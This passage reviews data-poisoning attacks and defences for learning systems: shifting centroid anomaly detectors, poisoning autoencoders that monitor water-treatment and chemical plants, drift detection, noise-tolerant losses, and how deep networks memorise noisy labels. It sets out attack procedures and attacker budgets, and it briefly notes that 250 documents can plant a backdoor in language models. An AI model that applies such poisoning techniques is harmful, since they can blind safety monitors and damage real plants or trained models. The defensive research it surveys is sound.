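The expected displacement never exceeds this value. An attacker who controls 5% of the stream can shift the centre by about 0.05 radii, one with 20% by 0.25 radii, and one with 50% by a full radius. Continuing the attack adds little once the displacement is close to this limit. With a window of 100 points and an attacker share of 20%, the displacement reaches half its limit after 86 points, counting both legitimate and malicious ones, and 91% after 300.

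The limit applies to the average, so a lucky run of attack points can exceed it. For an attacker share of 20%, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance allows a long-run standard deviation of up to 0.09 radii with a window of 100, and about 0.03 with a window of 1,000. An attacker who can keep trying might benefit from this variation, especially against a small window.

A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes the honest data does not drift, although drift is the reason the detector needs to keep learning. If honest traffic moves towards the attacker's target and settles there, the same calculation puts the limit at ν/(1 − ν) beyond the new honest mean, so the drift brings the limit closer to the target without any extra effort from the attacker.

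### The test on web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on requests to a web server at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany. They drew 2,950 normal requests from ten days of traffic and used Metasploit, a security testing tool, to generate 69 attack instances from 20 exploits. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. They set its radius so that it rejected 0.1% of normal requests.

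In the first experiment, the attacker controlled all the new data, and the detector kept 250 points, removing the nearest one whenever it added a new one. The attacker needed to insert between 2% and 35% of that number, or at most about 88 points. The shift was roughly half as fast as the formula i/n predicts, partly because the attacker had to send real requests. The mathematically optimal point may not correspond to any string of bytes, so the researchers approximated it by joining pieces of normal requests. They suggested hiding the result in a part of the request that servers ignore. The resulting requests can be very long, which might reveal the attack.

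So few points were enough because the exploits were already close to normal traffic, only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the ball. At that distance, unlimited memory would have helped little. Moving the centre by 0.179 radii takes 45 points against a detector that removes the mean and has a window of 250, and about 49 against one that starts with 250 points and never discards any.

Limiting the attacker's share works better. Since D = ν/(1 − ν), the attacker needs a share ν = D/(1 + D) of the stream, which ranged from 5.5% for the nearest exploit to 15.2% for the furthest. Simulated attacks agreed closely with these predictions. For the nearest exploit, the attack failed with 4.5% of the stream and succeeded with 6%. For the furthest, it failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

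Kloft and Laskov may be right that such shares could be prohibitively expensive on busy websites, but the server in their experiment received only about 14,500 requests a day. An attacker could make up 15.2% of its stream by adding about 2,600 requests a day, or one every 33 seconds.

### Watching the false alarms

The limit ν/(1 − ν) also assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. As the ball moves, some honest points on the far side fall outside it. The detector discards them, so they no longer pull the centre back. The attacker's share of the accepted data then rises, and the shift can accelerate.

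Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor the false-alarm rate, the fraction of honest points that the detector rejects. If it exceeds a maximum α, the system stops learning and returns to an earlier safe state. Under this rule, and if honest data is spread symmetrically along the direction of the attack, the expected displacement is at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, this comes to 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 if the detector rejected no honest points. On the web data, 0.5% was a workable maximum for α. The rule stops the shift from growing without limit, but it does not protect against an attacker who already controls a large enough share of the stream. In tests of the rule, the furthest exploit still succeeded when the attacker controlled 16% of the stream.

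To apply the rule, the defender has to know which rejected points are honest. Kloft and Laskov could check this on 500 requests they knew to be normal. For practical use, they suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate. Genuine drift also moves honest points outside the ball, so a firmware update could raise the false-alarm rate and stop the detector learning just when it needs to adapt.

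### Forgetting and memory

A detector must forget old data to follow genuine change, but forgetting also makes it easier for an attacker to shift. Suppose the mean of honest traffic moves, but by little enough that the detector still accepts the traffic. A detector with a window of 100 points moves its centre halfway to the new mean after 69 new points, while one that starts with 10,000 points and discards none needs another 10,000. An attacker who controls the new data needs 50 points to move the first detector's centre by half a radius and about 6,500 to move the second's.

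A larger window slows the model's response to both legitimate change and attacks, because a new point has the same weight in the mean whoever sent it. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise, but the limit ν/(1 − ν) does not depend on window size. A defender who can keep the attacker's share of the data small can therefore use a fairly small window, although chance affects the result more when the window is very small. If the attacker can supply most of the data, a large window only delays the attack.

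Limiting how much any one source contributes to training may therefore be more useful than slowing down learning from all sources. This is difficult in a home with one camera, because an attacker who controls the camera controls all its traffic.

### Telling hostile drift from genuine drift

Korycki and Krawczyk tried to build a drift detector that responds to genuine drift and ignores poisoning. They distinguish two kinds of attack. In an instance-based attack, the attacker corrupts separate examples, which can slow or distort the model's response to a real change. In a concept-based attack, the false examples form a coherent group that looks like a real change in the data. This can trigger retraining when nothing has changed, or cancel out the response to a real change. Both kinds of attack can waste the time of experts who label unusual examples.

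Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its inputs. It works as follows:

1. Take a batch of 25 to 100 examples, including their labels, and measure how badly the network reconstructs them.
2. Fit a line to the errors of recent batches to find their trend.
3. Test whether the previous trend helps to predict the new one, and signal drift if it doesn't.
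4. Train the network on the batch, so that it keeps up with the stream.

Two changes are meant to make step 4 safe. One reduces the influence of extreme examples on the network's training, and the other adds a model of noise that lets the network switch off inputs that look corrupted.

Korycki and Krawczyk compared this detector with five others on 12 streams of 1 to 9.6 million examples, one of which contained attacks by IoT botnets. They corrupted the streams by flipping 5% to 25% of the labels at random or by inserting 10 to 100 artificial concepts of 250 examples each. All the detectors worked with the same type of classifier. The new detector came first on every stream under both attacks. Its accuracy fell only gradually, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong, while the classifiers paired with the other detectors often came close to random guessing and did worse than that under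 the heaviest concept-based attacks.

The last result is surprising because 100 concepts of 250 examples make up only about 2.5% of even the shortest streams. The size of the new detector's advantage is also hard to judge, because the researchers define their main score as a relative loss of accuracy, so lower should be better, but they treat higher scores as better in their tables.

The tests also differ from the attacks the detector is meant to stop. Random flips are ordinary label noise, and none of the simulated attackers adapted to the detector. The artificial concepts arrived in short bursts, whereas a patient attacker would spread the change over many batches and keep each batch easy to reconstruct. Such an attacker might avoid both safeguards, which act on data that looks extreme or corrupted. The results show that a drift detector can tolerate a good deal of bad data, but not that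 it can recognise an adversary.

Korycki and Krawczyk expect some success in practice because hostile examples will usually be a small part of the stream, while genuine drift becomes more common. The same advantage protects the centroid detector, and an attacker who controls a large share of the data removes it.

### Autoencoders in industrial plants

The centroid detector is much simpler than the neural networks that now monitor industrial equipment. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) attacked autoencoders, which are networks that compress a sequence of sensor readings and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal operation reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error stays above a threshold for several readings in a row.

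The attacker in this study controls one sensor and knows how the detector works. They might want to report a low water level while the tank is full, so that the plant keeps pumping until the tank overflows. The detector would normally flag this, so the attacker first sends milder false readings to retrain it. The system retrains only on data that raised no alarm, so these readings must not trigger one either. The poisoned detector must also not start raising alarms about normal operation.

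Kravchik and colleagues used two methods to find these readings. One runs the training steps backwards to calculate the gradient of the detector's error on the planned attack, then follows that gradient. The other, which needs no gradient, moves halfway from the current readings towards the planned attack and checks whether the detector raises an alarm. If it does, the method tries a smaller step. Otherwise, the method adds the new readings to the training data, retrains the detector and continues from there.

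The researchers tested both methods on data from a small water-treatment plant in Singapore, trying seven attacks against detectors that read sequences of four different lengths. The halving method succeeded in 25 of 28 cases and the gradient method in 20. The successful attacks used at most 39 poisoned samples, each a stretch of false readings, and many needed only one or two.

These data sets were recordings, so the plant could not react to the false readings. The researchers therefore also attacked a simulated chemical plant in which controllers adjust the valves whenever a reading changes. This was much harder because a poisoned reading could shut the plant down too early, or change other sensors' readings in ways that set off the alarm. The researchers had to train one model to predict the plant's response and another to predict shutdowns. Using these models, the halving method succeeded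 in all four attacks with between 4 and 11 poisoned samples. Without poisoning, each attack had set off between 73 and 349 alerts. After poisoning, three set off none, and the fourth set off 71 immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

The study therefore does not support the idea that autoencoders are generally hard to shift. Its results match the centroid results for an attacker who supplies all the new data. On artificial signals, the researchers could make the detector accept almost any attack given unlimited time, although this often took several times as much poisoned data as the original training set contained. They did not test an attacker whose false readings were mixed with genuine readings from the same sensor.

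Halving the alarm threshold made several attacks fail, and on the water-treatment data the threshold could go even lower without causing false alarms. Longer input sequences also made attacks harder, while reducing detection accuracy only slightly. One attack needed a single poisoned sample against a detector reading 2 time steps, but 15 against a detector reading 30. The attacker's knowledge of the detector mattered too. Samples designed for an autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a different type of network, although they reduced its error on the planned attack.

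The researchers also ran two detectors side by side, one reading 2 time steps and the other 22, and raised an alarm if either found an anomaly. For one attack on artificial signals, poisoning the detectors separately took 8 and 5 samples, while poisoning both at once took 62. The attack still succeeded, but the attacker had to go undetected for much longer.

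## Training losses that tolerate random label noise

Noise-tolerant training keeps all the data, including the wrong labels, and changes the loss so that training produces nearly the same classifier as it would have with correct labels. Most of the defences described so far instead look for bad data or limit how much of it gets in. Nguyen and colleagues had noise-tolerant methods in mind in 2020 when they suggested borrowing from centralised learning.

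The methods work well against random flips, and can recover the right classifier even when most of one class is mislabelled. But they assume that every example in a class is equally likely to have its label flipped, and an attacker has no reason to flip labels that way. In the threshold task, an attacker can do lasting damage with fewer flips than these methods can fully correct when the flips are random, even if the defender knows exactly what fraction of the positive labels is wrong.

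### What noise tolerance means

A classifier's risk is its average loss over the whole distribution of examples. Let f* be the classifier with the lowest risk on clean labels, and f*_η the one with the lowest risk on noisy labels. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, call a loss noise-tolerant if the two are equally accurate on correctly labelled data:

P[sign f*(x) = y] = P[sign f*_η(x) = y].

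Here y is the correct label, +1 or −1, and the sign of the score f(x) is the prediction. The two classifiers may give different scores and make different mistakes, as long as they are right equally often. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) still builds on this definition.

A noise-tolerant loss need not be a good one, because the definition compares a loss only with itself. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) point out in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* that a loss equal to zero for every prediction would meet the definition.

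The 0-1 loss is noise-tolerant if every label flips with the same probability η, below one half. As shown earlier, a classifier with true error R then disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)R, so the classifier that is best on clean labels is also best on noisy ones. But minimising the 0-1 loss is computationally hard. Most training algorithms therefore minimise a convex loss, for which every local minimum is also a global minimum.

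### Why the usual losses fail

For a score t and a label y, the most common convex losses are

- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yt), which SVMs use;
- the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−yt)), which logistic regression uses;
- the exponential loss, exp(−yt).

With all three, a flipped label on an example that the classifier gets clearly right causes a very large loss. Training can reduce such losses by making the scores of clear cases less extreme, but this may move some close cases to the wrong side of the decision boundary.

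Manwani and Sastry show this with three inputs, 5, 10 and 11, of which only 11 is positive. On clean labels, the linear classifier with the lowest hinge loss has its boundary at about 10.4. If each label flips with probability 30%, the boundary moves to 8 and the classifier misclassifies 10. A line steep enough to separate 10 from 11 with a full margin would give 5 a score of −11, so the loss on 5 would be 12 whenever its label was flipped. The average loss over the three inputs would be 1.6, compared with 0.82 for the flatter line with its boundary at 8.

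They give similar examples for the other two losses, but the logistic example depends on fixing the slope of the score at 1. If training can also choose the slope, the boundary settles at about 10.2 and all three predictions stay correct.

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, prove a much stronger result that does not fix the slope. Boosting combines simple rules into a weighted vote, and AdaBoost, its best-known form, sets the weights by minimising the exponential loss. Long and Servedio cover a broad class of smooth convex losses, including the exponential and logistic. For any such loss and any noise rate above zero, they construct a data set that is easy to learn without noise, but on which the noisy minimiser gets half the examples wrong. It has two features and four examples, all positive:

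- one at (1, 0);
- two at (γ, −γ);
- one at (γ, 5γ).

The small number γ depends on the loss and the noise rate. The first feature is positive in all four examples, so a classifier that uses it alone makes no mistakes.

With the logistic loss, 10% noise and γ = 0.05, the best weights are about 2.9 for the first feature and 3.5 for the second. The two examples at (0.05, −0.05) get a score of 0.05 × 2.9 − 0.05 × 3.5, which is negative, so the classifier gets both wrong. A larger first weight would fix this but increase the loss on flipped copies of the example at (1, 0). The example at (0.05, 0.25) increases the second weight. Long and Servedio show that stopping training early or limiting the total weight does not solve the problem.

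Their construction does rely on a linear classifier, which has to trade errors on some examples against errors on others. A sufficiently flexible model can give each input its own best score, and van Rooyen and colleagues show that any loss suited to classification is then noise-tolerant. In *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) therefore attribute the failure to linear separators rather than convex losses. The disagreement is more about emphasis than mathematics. Linear models still have the problem, and more flexible models need more data.

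Unlike most convex losses, the squared loss, (t − y)², tolerates random label flips. Manwani and Sastry prove that flipping each label with probability η < 1/2 multiplies every weight of the best linear classifier by 1 − 2η, which shrinks the scores but doesn't change their signs.

They also compared the losses on the Iris data, a standard set of flower measurements, by training on noisy labels and testing on the same flowers with the original labels. The table gives the accuracy.

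| Training method | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss | 97.5% | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| SVM (hinge loss) | 98.7% | 89.5% | 83.7% |
| Logistic regression | 98.7% | 91.7% | 90.1% |
| Least squares (squared loss) | 92.7% | 91.5% | 90.1% |

Least squares lost little accuracy as label noise increased, which the theory predicts, but its initial accuracy was so low that it matched logistic regression only at 30% noise.

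### Symmetric losses

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, found a simple condition that makes a loss tolerate uniform random flips. For every score t, the losses under the two labels must add up to the same constant:

L(t, +1) + L(t, −1) = K.

If a classifier has risk R on clean labels, a flipped label replaces a loss of L with K − L. The noisy risk is therefore

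(1 − η)R + η(K − R) = (1 − 2η)R + ηK.

This is the formula for the 0-1 loss with K in place of 1, and it preserves the ranking of classifiers for the same reason. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(βyt)), meets the condition with K = 1. With β = 1, a score of 2 has a loss of 0.12 if the label is positive and 0.88 if it is negative. The ramp loss, a hinge loss with a cap, also meets the condition. Both losses limit the damage from a confident mistake, but neither is convex, so gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. Ghosh and colleagues ran gradient descent from three starting points and kept the best result.

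A convex loss can meet the condition only if it can fall below zero without limit. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that the "unhinged" loss, 1 − yt, is the only such loss, apart from rescaled or shifted versions. For a linear classifier without an offset, minimising this loss with a limit on the size of the weights gives weights proportional to the average of yx over the training data. This solution is easy to compute, but an example's influence grows with its distance from the origin. An attacker who can choose features as well as labels could therefore distort the weights with a few distant examples.

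Ghosh and colleagues found that classifiers trained with the sigmoid and ramp losses were much more accurate than SVMs on artificial data designed to be hard for SVMs. In one data set, half of each class lay far from the boundary, and much further on one side than the other. With 10% random flips, an SVM's accuracy fell to 77.8%, while the sigmoid and ramp losses gave at least 96% even with 40% flips. The gains on real data were smaller. On breast-cancer records with 40% flips, the ramp loss reached 93.2%, the sigmoid loss 92.6% and the SVM 88.8%. On heart-disease records with 30% flips, the ramp loss reached 79.1% and the SVM 77.4%, but each figure varied by nearly 10 points between runs.

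### Correcting the loss for two flip rates

Under class-conditional noise, positive labels flip with probability ρ₊ and negative labels with probability ρ₋, where ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) showed how to correct almost any loss ℓ for this noise if the rates are known.

They look for a corrected loss ℓ̃ that equals the clean loss when averaged over the random flips. This gives one equation for true positives and one for true negatives:

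- (1 − ρ₊) ℓ̃(t, +1) + ρ₊ ℓ̃(t, −1) = ℓ(t, +1);
- (1 − ρ₋) ℓ̃(t, −1) + ρ₋ ℓ̃(t, +1) = ℓ(t, −1).

The solution is

- ℓ̃(t, +1) = [(1 − ρ₋) ℓ(t, +1) − ρ₊ ℓ(t, −1)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋);
- ℓ̃(t, −1) = [(1 − ρ₊) ℓ(t, −1) − ρ₋ ℓ(t, +1)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

Substituting these into the first equation confirms the result. The coefficients of ℓ(t, −1) are −(1 − ρ₊)ρ₊ and ρ₊(1 − ρ₊), which cancel. The coefficients of ℓ(t, +1) add up to (1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ₋) − ρ₊ρ₋, which equals 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ and cancels the denominator, leaving ℓ(t, +1). The second equation works the same way.

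Suppose 60% of positives and no negatives have flipped labels. The corrected 0-1 loss is then as follows.

| Label in the data | Loss for predicting positive | Loss for predicting negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Negative | 1 | 0 |

A truly positive example is labelled positive 40% of the time. Predicting "positive" for it gives an average loss of 0.4 × (−1.5) + 0.6 × 1 = 0, and predicting "negative" gives an average loss of 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 1. Correct labels would give the same losses.

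For every classifier, the average corrected loss on noisy labels equals the average original loss on clean labels, so the correction also works in Long and Servedio's example. With the right noise rate and enough data, minimising the corrected logistic loss gives the same linear classifier as training on clean labels. The corrected logistic loss is still convex because the correction only adds a multiple of the score. The corrected hinge loss is generally not convex, and Natarajan and colleagues had to approximate it.

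The correction also makes the loss more variable. With flip rates of 60% for one class and zero for the other, the main term in the error bound is four times as large as without noise, and offsetting this takes sixteen times as many examples. As the sum of the two rates approaches 1, the denominator in the corrected loss approaches zero and the method fails. The sum is already 1 for a detector that learns only from data presumed normal, because its flip rate for malicious examples is 100%.

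### Moving the cut-off

Natarajan and colleagues' second method starts from the probability that an input is positive. Let p(x) be this probability under correct labels, and p̃(x) the probability that the label in the noisy data is positive. Then

p̃(x) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) p(x) + ρ₋.

The best classifier on clean data predicts "positive" when p(x) is above one half. By the formula, this is the same as predicting "positive" when p̃(x) is above

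α = (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2.

In the threshold task, inputs from 0.5 upward are positive. If 60% of these inputs have randomly flipped labels and no negative labels are flipped, the probability of a positive label is 0.4 for inputs from 0.5 upward and zero for the rest. Ordinary training uses a cut-off of 0.5 for this probability, so it classifies every input as negative. The corrected cut-off is (1 − 0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.2, so the corrected classifier gets every input right.

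A learner can apply the same correction during training by weighting the losses, with a weight of 1 − α for examples labelled positive and α for those labelled negative. Here the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so a mistake on a positive label counts four times as much as one on a negative label. Positive labels get more weight because they are all correct, while more than a third of the negative labels are false. The weights are never negative, so a convex loss stays convex and ordinary SVM software can train the model.

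If the two flip rates are equal, α is one half and the weighted SVM is an ordinary SVM. Natarajan and colleagues call weighted SVMs provably noise-tolerant, whereas Manwani and Sastry proved that the hinge loss is not noise-tolerant even under uniform noise. Both results are correct because the guarantee for the weighted method includes a term for how far the chosen family of classifiers falls short of the lowest possible loss on the noisy data. This term can be large for linear classifiers and vanishes only for sufficiently flexible ones. The corrected loss has an advantage here because its average matches the clean loss for every classifier, including linear ones.

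Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, instead weight each example by the probability of its label under clean data divided by the probability under noisy data. In the 60% case, a truly positive example labelled "positive" gets a weight of 1/0.4, or 2.5, and one labelled "negative" gets a weight of 0. The method works with any loss and keeps convex losses convex, but it needs a good estimate of p̃(x) as well as the flip rates.

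### How the two methods did in tests

Natarajan and colleagues reached 98.5% accuracy with the corrected logistic loss on an artificial data set whose classes a straight line could separate, when 40% of the labels in each class were wrong. On a harder artificial set with curved, overlapping classes, the weighted SVM reached 90.8% with clean labels and 88.5% with 40% of labels flipped.

The experiments also used six standard real data sets. The table gives accuracy when both classes had the same flip rate. The second column is the larger class's share of the full data set, which is roughly the accuracy of always predicting that class.

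| Data | Larger class | Corrected loss, 20% | Corrected loss, 40% | Weighted SVM, 20% | Weighted SVM, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 70.7% | 70.1% | 67.8% | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| Diabetes | 65.1% | 76.0% | 65.9% | 66.4% | 65.9% |
| Thyroid | 69.8% | 87.8% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 66.3% |
| German credit | 70.0% | 71.8% | 67.2% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| Heart | 55.6% | 83.0% | 57.0% | 61.5% | 54.8% |
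| Image | 57.0% | 82.5% | 63.5% | 92.0% | 63.5% |

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their methods tolerate moderate to high amounts of noise. For the corrected loss, the results mostly support this at 20% noise but not at 40%. At 40%, the corrected loss was clearly better than always giving the same answer only on the thyroid and image data, and the weighted SVM only on the image data. The three earlier methods tested for comparison were often no better. Most of the data sets have fewer than 1,000 examples, and in theory noise near one half requires far more data, so the results don't contradict the proofs. They do show that a guarantee for unlimited data may mean little when there are only a few hundred examples.

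### Estimating the two rates

In practice, the flip rates are unknown. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) explain in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* that one cannot estimate them from noisy data without some assumption about the clean data. If 30% of the labels for some kind of input are negative, the labels may be noisy, or that kind of input may really be negative 30% of the time.

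Methods for estimating the noise rates usually assume that p(x) is 0 for at least one input and 1 for another. The formula for p̃(x) then gives a lowest value of ρ₋ and a highest value of 1 − ρ₊. The learner can therefore fit a model of p̃(x) to the noisy labels and calculate both rates from the model's lowest and highest values. Liu and Tao use this approach, as do Menon and colleagues. Later papers call the inputs where p(x) is 0 or 1 anchor points.

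Without anchor points, the estimates are wrong. Suppose the true rates are 20% for positives and 10% for negatives, but even the clearest positives have a p(x) of only 0.7. The highest p̃(x) is then 0.59, so the estimate of ρ₊ is 41% instead of 20%. The cut-off becomes 0.345 instead of 0.45, and the classifier labels an input positive whenever p(x) is above 0.35. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) notes that more data does not help. That paper and *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) propose estimators that do not need anchor points.

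Natarajan and colleagues instead chose the noise rates by trying different values and keeping those that did best on held-out noisy data. *Anchored Discrete Factor Analysis* (2015) also considers settings where a few trustworthy observations are enough to estimate the rates.

Some goals don't require knowing the flip rates. Menon and colleagues prove that the same classifier has the lowest balanced error, the average of the error rates on positives and negatives, on both noisy and clean data. It uses the overall share of positive labels as its cut-off. In the 60% case this share is 0.2, which equals the corrected cut-off because half the inputs are truly positive.

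A wrong estimate may do no harm if the classes are clearly separate. In the 60% case, any estimate of ρ₊ above 20% puts the cut-off below 0.4 and gives a perfect classifier. An estimate of 10% puts it at 0.45, and the classifier labels everything negative. For ambiguous inputs, even a small error moves the boundary. The cut-off depends only on the difference between the two rates, so two errors of the same size and direction cancel out, while errors in opposite directions add up. When Natarajan and colleagues changed the rates they gave their methods by 0.1 to 0.4, accuracy averaged over the six real data sets mostly stayed close to the accuracy with the true rates.

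### The same correction against an attacker

Natarajan and colleagues include deliberate corruption by an adversary when they introduce the problem of noisy labels, but their proofs cover only random flips. They mention labels chosen by an adversary as a harder model for future work.

In the threshold task, suppose an attacker flips the label of every positive example between 0.5 and 0.7. That is 40% of the positives, compared with 60% in the random case. If the defender knows that exactly 40% of positives and no negatives were flipped, the corrected cut-off is (1 − 0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.3.

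| | Random flips | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positives flipped | 60% | 40% |
| Corrected cut-off | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Observed positive rate, inputs from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Observed positive rate, inputs above 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Error after correction | 0% | 20% |

Inputs between 0.5 and 0.7 have no positive labels left, and neither do the true negatives, so no cut-off on the observed rate of positive labels can separate the two groups. The classifier therefore makes the same 20% error with the correction as without it. Liu and Tao's weights do not help either, because each false label between 0.5 and 0.7 gets a weight of 1, the same as a correct negative label.

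The corrected loss even favours the wrong classifier. At a flip rate of 40%, predicting "positive" has a corrected 0-1 loss of −2/3 if the label is positive and 1 if it is negative. The true threshold of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.3 × (−2/3) + 0.2 × 1 = 0. The false threshold of 0.7 removes the second term, so its average loss is −0.2, although its true error is 20%.

These methods all assume that every example in a class is equally likely to have its label flipped. If that is false, knowing the average flip rate is not enough, because an average of 40% can mean a rate of 40% everywhere, or 100% in one region of the data and zero elsewhere.

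A defender who knew the true flip rate could at least notice that something was wrong. If 40% of positives had randomly flipped labels, no kind of input could be labelled positive more than 60% of the time, but inputs above 0.7 always are. The average 0-1 loss of −0.2 is also impossible for clean data. But for this check, the defender has to get the flip rate from outside the noisy data, such as from a sample of trusted labels. A defender who estimated it from the extremes of p̃(x), which are 0 and 1, would conclude that there was no noise.

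### Letting the flip rate vary

Some noise-tolerant methods drop this assumption and allow instance-dependent noise, which *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes as common in practice. These methods still need some other restriction on the flip rate η(x), because without one, the attacked data in the threshold task fits a true threshold of 0.7 as well as one of 0.5.

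A common restriction is that the noise rate η(x) stays below one half for every input. Manwani and Sastry prove that the 0-1 loss is then noise-tolerant if some classifier in the chosen family makes no mistakes on clean data. Ghosh and colleagues extend this result to the sigmoid and ramp losses when the slope β is large enough. The squared loss is not noise-tolerant under this restriction, even when a line separates the classes perfectly.

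If no classifier in the family is perfect, uneven noise can change which one has the lowest risk on noisy labels. Manwani and Sastry give an example with 16 points, in which the best line gets two points wrong and another line gets four wrong. The lines share one error. The best line's other error is on a point with a flip rate of 12.5%, while the worse line's other three are on points with flip rates of 40%. An error on a point with flip rate η(x) raises the noisy risk in proportion to 1 − 2η(x), which is 0.75 for the first point and 0.2 for each of the other three. Those three errors total 0.6, so the worse line has the lower noisy risk. Ghosh and colleagues show that, for losses that meet their symmetry condition, the noisy minimiser has a clean risk of at most 5ε if the lowest possible clean risk is ε and no flip rate exceeds 40%.

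An attacker doesn't have to keep flip rates below one half. The threshold attack flips every label between 0.5 and 0.7, so η(x) is 1 there. With a budget of 20% of the labels, an attacker can flip more than half the labels in any region that contains less than 40% of the data. The defender would therefore need evidence that no part of the data is mostly corrupted, which is much harder to get than an estimate of the overall noise rate.

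Other methods assume that the clean data has a particular form. *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (2017) describes a 2016 approach that assumes a single-index model, in which the probability of a positive label depends only on one weighted sum of the features. The assumption helps if it is true, but data with an attacker's flipped labels can also fit such a model, as it does in the threshold task.

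Instance-dependent methods are usually tested on flips that are still random, so the tests don't show whether the methods would work against an attacker. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a common recipe that gives each example a flip probability based on its features, then uses randomly drawn vectors to decide which wrong label it is likely to get. The benchmark's own version uses a model's predictions and uncertainty to make the errors more realistic. Such errors would tend to fall on ambiguous cases, and in Xiao and colleagues' SVM experiments, flips near the boundary did less damage than any other kind.

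## Noisy labels in deep networks

Deep networks have enough weights to memorise every label in a training set, including the wrong ones. However, they usually learn regular examples first, so mislabelled examples tend to have a high loss early in training. Many methods therefore give high-loss examples less influence, or none.

These methods work well against random flips, but an attacker can choose false labels that a network learns easily. In a 2026 test of one such attack, a loss-based filter had to delete about 60% of the training images to catch 90% of the false labels. The attacker may also need to corrupt only a small part of the data. In another study, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models trained on billions of words.

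### Learning random labels by heart

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after replacing every label with a random one. An Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test images, which is about what guessing achieves with ten classes. With correct labels, it also reached 100% in training, but it classified 86% to 89% of the test images correctly. Learning the random labels took at most a few times as long as learning the correct ones. On ImageNet, a larger version of the network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

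The usual ways of discouraging memorisation did not reliably prevent it. With them in use, the ImageNet network still learned about 90% of the random labels, although a different network failed to learn random labels on CIFAR-10. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted every label by learning the real pattern and memorising the exceptions. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

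Memorisation also undermines the corrected losses for known flip rates. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) point out in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* that a network that can memorise its training set minimises one common corrected loss by predicting every noisy label, just as it would without the correction.

The finding still stands, but theorists draw a limited conclusion from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that it shows a network's architecture alone is not enough to predict how well the network will do on new data, not that deep networks cannot generalise.

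### Regular examples first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, asked whether networks also memorise real data. They trained a small network 100 times, each time from a new random starting point and for one epoch (a single pass through the data). On real data, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, whereas random inputs were all about equally hard. The easy real examples presumably fit patterns that many examples share and that a network can learn quickly.

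Arpit and colleagues also measured how often a tiny change to an image changed the predicted class. This happened much more often in networks trained on noise, which suggests a more complicated decision boundary. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise.

If so, a network should at first give a mislabelled example its correct label. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports this. With 40% of the labels wrong, the network predicted the correct label for 95.7% of the mislabelled examples after five epochs, and had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Even with 80% wrong, it got 82.8% of the mislabelled examples right at that stage. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, and after 200 epochs the network had memorised at least 96% of the wrong labels.

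Language models can behave the same way. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained them on sums, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct answer, 5485, to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although the training data never contained those answers. They later memorised the wrong answers and still solved new sums almost perfectly.

In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks that used the whole training set for every update, rather than a few examples at a time, initially learned the wrong labels faster than the correct ones, the reverse of the usual order. This happened on both modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. The proposed explanation is that a wrong label can produce a larger gradient than a correct one.

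Stopping training before memorisation begins isn't always best either. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes networks trained to tell cats from dogs with a fifth of the labels randomised. Some of the larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after memorising all the random labels.

### A loss between two extremes

Networks usually train with the cross-entropy loss, −log f, where f is the probability the network gives to the example's label. Like the logistic loss, it has no upper limit. The mean absolute error, which equals 2 − 2f here, never exceeds 2. Its values for all possible labels of an example add up to a constant, so it meets the symmetry condition for several classes. With ten classes, it tolerates uniform random flips of up to 90% of the labels, because the correct label is still the most common in each class.

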